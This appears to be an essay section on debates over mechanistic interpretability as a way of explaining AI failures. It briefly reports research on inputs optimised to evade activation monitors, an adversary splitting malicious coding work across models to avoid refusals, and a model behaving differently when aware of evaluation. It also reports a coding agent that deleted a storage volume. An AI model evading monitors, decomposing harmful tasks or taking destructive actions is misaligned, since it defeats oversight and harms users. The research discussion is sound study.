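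Kästner and Crook also accept that mechanistic explanation takes a lot of time and labour. The curve-detecting circuit in InceptionV1 has over 50,000 parameters, and its discoverers could describe its algorithm in a few sentences. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, enough for 3.5 million circuits of that size. Kästner and Crook expect the real task to be much smaller, because patterns recur within a model, software can automate some of the work, and findings from one model may carry over to another. They even see an advantage in the slowness, because political institutions would have more time to react if regulators required some mechanistic understanding before high-stakes use. For an engineer who has to explain a recent failure, the slowness would probably be a disadvantage.

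### Finding a failure in order to repair it

A more practical reason to find the responsible components is to change them. Orgad and colleagues point out that retraining a flawed model is expensive and may introduce new problems. If developers knew which components caused a fault, they could alter those and leave the rest unchanged. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that this is not yet fully practical.

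Another of Simon's examples shows why finding a faulty component can be hard. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar would have to try about 50 billion billion combinations on average. But if the lock is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 tries are enough. A faulty component is similarly easy to find if correcting it produces a visible improvement. In Ko's simulated robot, switching off the suppressor alone produced no visible improvement, because the drive compensated.

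When backup components hide the effects of individual components, the investigator has to test combinations to locate the source of a failure. A model with 1,000 candidate components requires 1,000 tests of single components but 499,500 tests of pairs, and far more for larger groups.

The case for repair also depends on how well the alternatives work. Orgad and colleagues cite the AxBench benchmark, on which prompting and fine-tuning often controlled models better than interpretability methods did. A company may reasonably choose the simpler repair even when researchers know exactly which components produced the failure.

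### The argument from complex systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott criticized the whole approach in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that AI models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of components have countless weak, nonlinear connections and the whole is more than the sum of its parts. Scientists, they argue, rarely explain such systems from the smallest parts up. Meteorologists don't track every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain behavior by adding up the contributions of individual neurons.

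Simon had used the same phrase more cautiously. *Complex systems* (2011), a blog post about social science, quotes him as saying that it is true "not in an ultimate, metaphysical sense" but in the pragmatic sense that even someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction will find it hard to work out what the whole does. On this reading, complexity makes it difficult but not impossible to explain the whole from its parts.

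Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that anyone could compress the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, into an explanation of less than a kilobyte. If that were possible, a much smaller model could probably have done the same job. They expect a short explanation to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

The compression argument shows that a readable account of an entire model will be incomplete. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a summary that warns of rare failures, but it matters less after an incident. To explain why an agent deleted a particular volume, an investigator has to account for only one output from one recorded input. That doesn't require compressing the whole model, so the explanation might be complete.

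Hendrycks and Hiscott also concluded in May 2025 that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent". In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

That now looks too harsh, because researchers have since used internal directions to reveal misbehaviour that ordinary tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed, and have traced emergent misalignment to a handful of features. But these successes also partly support Hendrycks and Hiscott, who recommend *representation engineering*. This approach finds and alters patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing the circuits behind them. Hendrycks helped develop it, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. Kästner and Crook count representation engineering as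 a kind of mechanistic interpretability, so the disagreement is partly about terminology.

### The "causal–mechanistic paradigm"

A series of Alignment Forum posts from late 2025, *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities*, criticises what it calls the "causal–mechanistic paradigm". This is the belief that researchers can break an AI system into smaller causal components and then use them to reconstruct precise explanations of its behaviour. According to the series, safety research in this tradition makes two unstated assumptions:

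1. *Fixity of structure.* As AI becomes more capable, the structural properties of AI systems will change little enough that researchers' techniques for identifying them still apply.
2. *Reliability of extrapolation.* Researchers can reliably draw conclusions about a system's safety from those structural properties.

New architectures threaten the assumption of fixed structure. Mamba, for example, processes text by updating a running state instead of using explicit attention, so researchers had to adapt the tools they had built for transformers. They succeeded, and the critics acknowledge that such changes have been minor so far. These changes have only meant extra work for researchers, but a more radical one could make current tools useless.

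Deployment could undermine the assumption about extrapolation. Suppose researchers build probes that detect goals in a model by itself. A company then gives the model tools and an external memory, and some of what made up its goals is now in a file of notes. The critics worry that the probes might no longer respond. But a goal in a file has no effect on the model's actions until the model reads it, at which point the information must pass through its activations. Files are also much easier for investigators to read than activations. The example still shows that a probe may need retesting inside the agent, and that an investigation of the model alone could miss where a goal came from.

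Combinations of models are a harder case. The critics cite a 2024 study by Jones and colleagues in which an adversary who wanted code with security holes gave the difficult but harmless parts of the work to a well-protected model and the simple, malicious parts to a weaker one. The protected model was given no task it would have refused. Because the plan was never in that model, researchers could explain each of its outputs completely and still not discover what the adversary was doing.

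The critics also argue that structure and behaviour are only loosely linked, even within one model. In 2024, Luke Bailey and colleagues searched for inputs that would make a model give harmful answers without its activations triggering monitors. The monitors missed nearly all of these attacks, which still produced harmful answers more than 90% of the time. A model can evidently produce the same behaviour in several ways, so a monitor that recognises only some of them can miss harmful behaviour. But the researchers optimised their inputs to evade the monitors, which ordinary users don't do, and each harmful answer still had a cause inside the model.

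### Computational irreducibility

Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a thousand years without simulating every day in between. Ecologists have no such shortcut for predicting what an invasive species will do. A system is *computationally irreducible* if nobody can predict its later state without working through the intermediate steps. Applied to AI agents, the argument runs as follows:

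1. Organisms and their environments often form irreducible systems, because many parts interact in nonlinear ways and create new situations.
2. Advanced AI agents and their environments are similar in these respects.
3. An agent and its environment are therefore probably irreducible too.
4. The most efficient way to find out what the agent will do in an environment is therefore to run it there, and studying its internals provides no shortcut.

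The second step is only an analogy, and it fits some agents better than others. An agent that books train tickets through a fixed interface may be far more predictable than a forest.

Even if the conclusion is right, it is about prediction, not explanation. In Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and every other cell is dead at the next step. Nobody has a general shortcut for predicting what a large pattern will look like after a million steps. But the rules fully explain why any given cell is alive, because they show how its state followed from the step before.

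Irreducibility doesn't prevent an investigator with a complete record of a failed session from explaining the failure, because the record already contains the intermediate steps. At most, it makes it impossible to forecast an agent's whole trajectory exactly without running the agent. Rougher forecasts can still work. If an agent's credentials don't allow it to delete volumes, an engineer can predict from the permissions, rather than from the model's components, that the agent won't delete one with those credentials, however the session goes.

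### The microprocessor experiment

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the methods of neuroscience on a device that engineers already understood. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors, running three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. All three games started in 1,565 cases, none started in 1,560, and only some started in the other 385.

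Some of these transistors were necessary for only one game, but Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that are not specific to any game. Recordings were also misleading. The activity of five transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although none of them was directly involved in setting it.

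Researchers could easily mislabel an attention head. If disabling a head stops an agent from deleting storage volumes, they might call it a deletion head, but it might carry identifiers or punctuation that many other commands also need.

The study does not seem to be evidence against explaining systems by their parts, though it is often read that way. The explanation Jonas and Kording consider satisfactory is itself a decomposition. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and combines numbers held in registers, and each of the units that do this consists of smaller circuits. The experiment went wrong because it removed parts at too low a level while the chip was doing many things at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that the removals would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. This is an argument for simple, isolated tests, at least for finding out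 what a part computes.

Jonas and Kording could record every transistor and perform any experiment they liked, and they argue that unlimited data of this kind would not have produced understanding. More removals can't supply what is missing from a list of which transistor removals stop which games. They mention the stricter standard of understanding a part well enough to replace it with a synthetic one. The hand-set curve detectors in InceptionV1 nearly met that standard.

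The chip also suggests a limit to explaining failures by studying components. If Donkey Kong crashed because of a mistake in the game's code, every transistor would be working correctly, and an engineer would do better to read the code.

### Choosing a level

Williams and colleagues argue that no single level of description is the truly mechanistic one. One neuroscientist may treat a neuron's firing as a simple step in a larger mechanism, while another explains the firing itself in terms of ion channels. Interpretability researchers can likewise study large patterns as well as small parts, so Williams and colleagues reject the charge by Hendrycks and Hiscott that the field is reductionist. They recommend *explanatory pluralism*, which means using different models of the same system for different purposes, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception.

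Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, distinguishes between describing a part by itself, by its components, and by its role in a larger mechanism. The hypothetical copying head illustrates all three. By itself, it copies the identifier of the volume mentioned last. Its components are the queries, keys and values that make it attend to that identifier. Its role in the coding agent is to supply the target of a command, but in a program that only summarises logs, the same head might supply a name for the summary. Its role therefore depends partly on the surrounding system, and studying the head alone could not reveal it. Whether the head malfunctions is a separate question, and the answer depends on which account of function is used.

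Pluralism could become an excuse to accept any explanation that someone finds useful, but experiments limit this. If a proposed circuit predicts the wrong output when researchers alter a component, it is wrong about that intervention, whatever purpose it serves. But experiments alone can't determine whether an investigator should describe the copying head, the agent or the company's whole deletion procedure.

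### Judging explanations by their use

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's disappointment with the field's progress and says that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. The obstacles it lists include self-repair and the growing importance of tool use and interactions over many turns. The team doesn't rule out that more ambitious work could succeed, but regards it as one bet among several.

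The Google DeepMind team now measures progress by *proxy tasks*, which are practical problems on current models that stand in for problems expected later. It also tries the simplest methods first. Its main example is Anthropic's suppression of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which succeeded using a direction from a single pair of prompts and only a partial understanding of the model. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of research. The team spent much of 2024 on them, and says it would have learned faster by testing them on practical tasks than by measuring how accurately they reconstructed activations.

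The same example shows why some causal understanding is still necessary. Google DeepMind recognises that a core difficulty is telling whether the extra misbehaviour comes from removing the model's awareness of the test or from a side effect of the intervention. Success on a proxy task can't settle this unless the task distinguishes between these two causes.

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one researcher objected that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful. Others replied that most progress is incremental and that modest methods can substantially reduce risk. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that once researchers measure success by interventions, they stop trying to understand the model. It says natural language autoencoders achieve neither successful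 intervention nor understanding, since nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description and the descriptions may be false. These weaknesses are real, but the conclusion is too broad, because such descriptions helped Anthropic connect Claude Opus 4.6's unexpected Russian replies to faulty training data, which it could then look for.

Orgad and colleagues offer a more precise version of the practical standard. They call interpretability research *actionable* if it leads people to make decisions outside the field that they would not otherwise have made. They rate actionability by how specific the proposed action is and how well researchers have tested it. They don't demand that all research meet this standard immediately, and they accept that exploratory work can lead to uses nobody foresaw.

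By this measure, a correct explanation may be of little use. Suppose someone had traced the PocketOS deletion to particular attention heads. Railway would still have needed to delay deletions, and it could have decided to do so without the trace. Anthropic might have learned from the trace how to make the model check before deleting, but only if the finding applied to other sessions too. Since the trace could be equally accurate whether or not it was useful, usefulness is a better guide to which explanation to look for than to whether an explanation is right.

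### What the two sides disagree about

Much of this dispute is about feasibility, so new results could change any side's judgement. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that component explanation is unlikely to work and deserves less money, though they don't try to prove it impossible. Kästner and Crook think it is worth the effort where the stakes are high. Google DeepMind has moved most of its work elsewhere without declaring the ambitious goal unreachable.

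More evidence would help less in deciding where a mechanism ends. In 1996 the engineer Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to design a circuit on a programmable chip that could tell two tones apart. Some parts of the chip had no connection to the path from input to output, but the circuit needed them because it relied on electromagnetic effects between neighbouring parts. Anyone working from the wiring diagram would have wrongly left those parts out of the mechanism. *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities* uses this case to show that a system can depend on features of its hardware that its designers ignored.

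Craver proposes a test for such cases. Roughly, something in a system belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing it changes the behaviour, and changing the behaviour also changes it. An agent's file of notes passes because editing the notes alters what the agent does, and giving the agent a different task alters the notes. An automatic log that the agent can't affect fails, so it is an input to the mechanism and not a part of it. But a database that the agent both reads and edits also meets these two conditions. Investigators must then decide whether the database is part of the system, and those with different responsibilities may reasonably disagree.

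The deepest disagreement is about what an explanation should provide. Jonas and Kording want a description of how a system processes information. According to the argument from irreducibility, people who can't predict a system don't understand it. Orgad and colleagues want something people can act on. An accurate trace of one deletion command could meet the first standard for that command without meeting the other two. So a critic who calls the trace useless and a researcher who calls it an explanation may agree about everything that happened inside the model.
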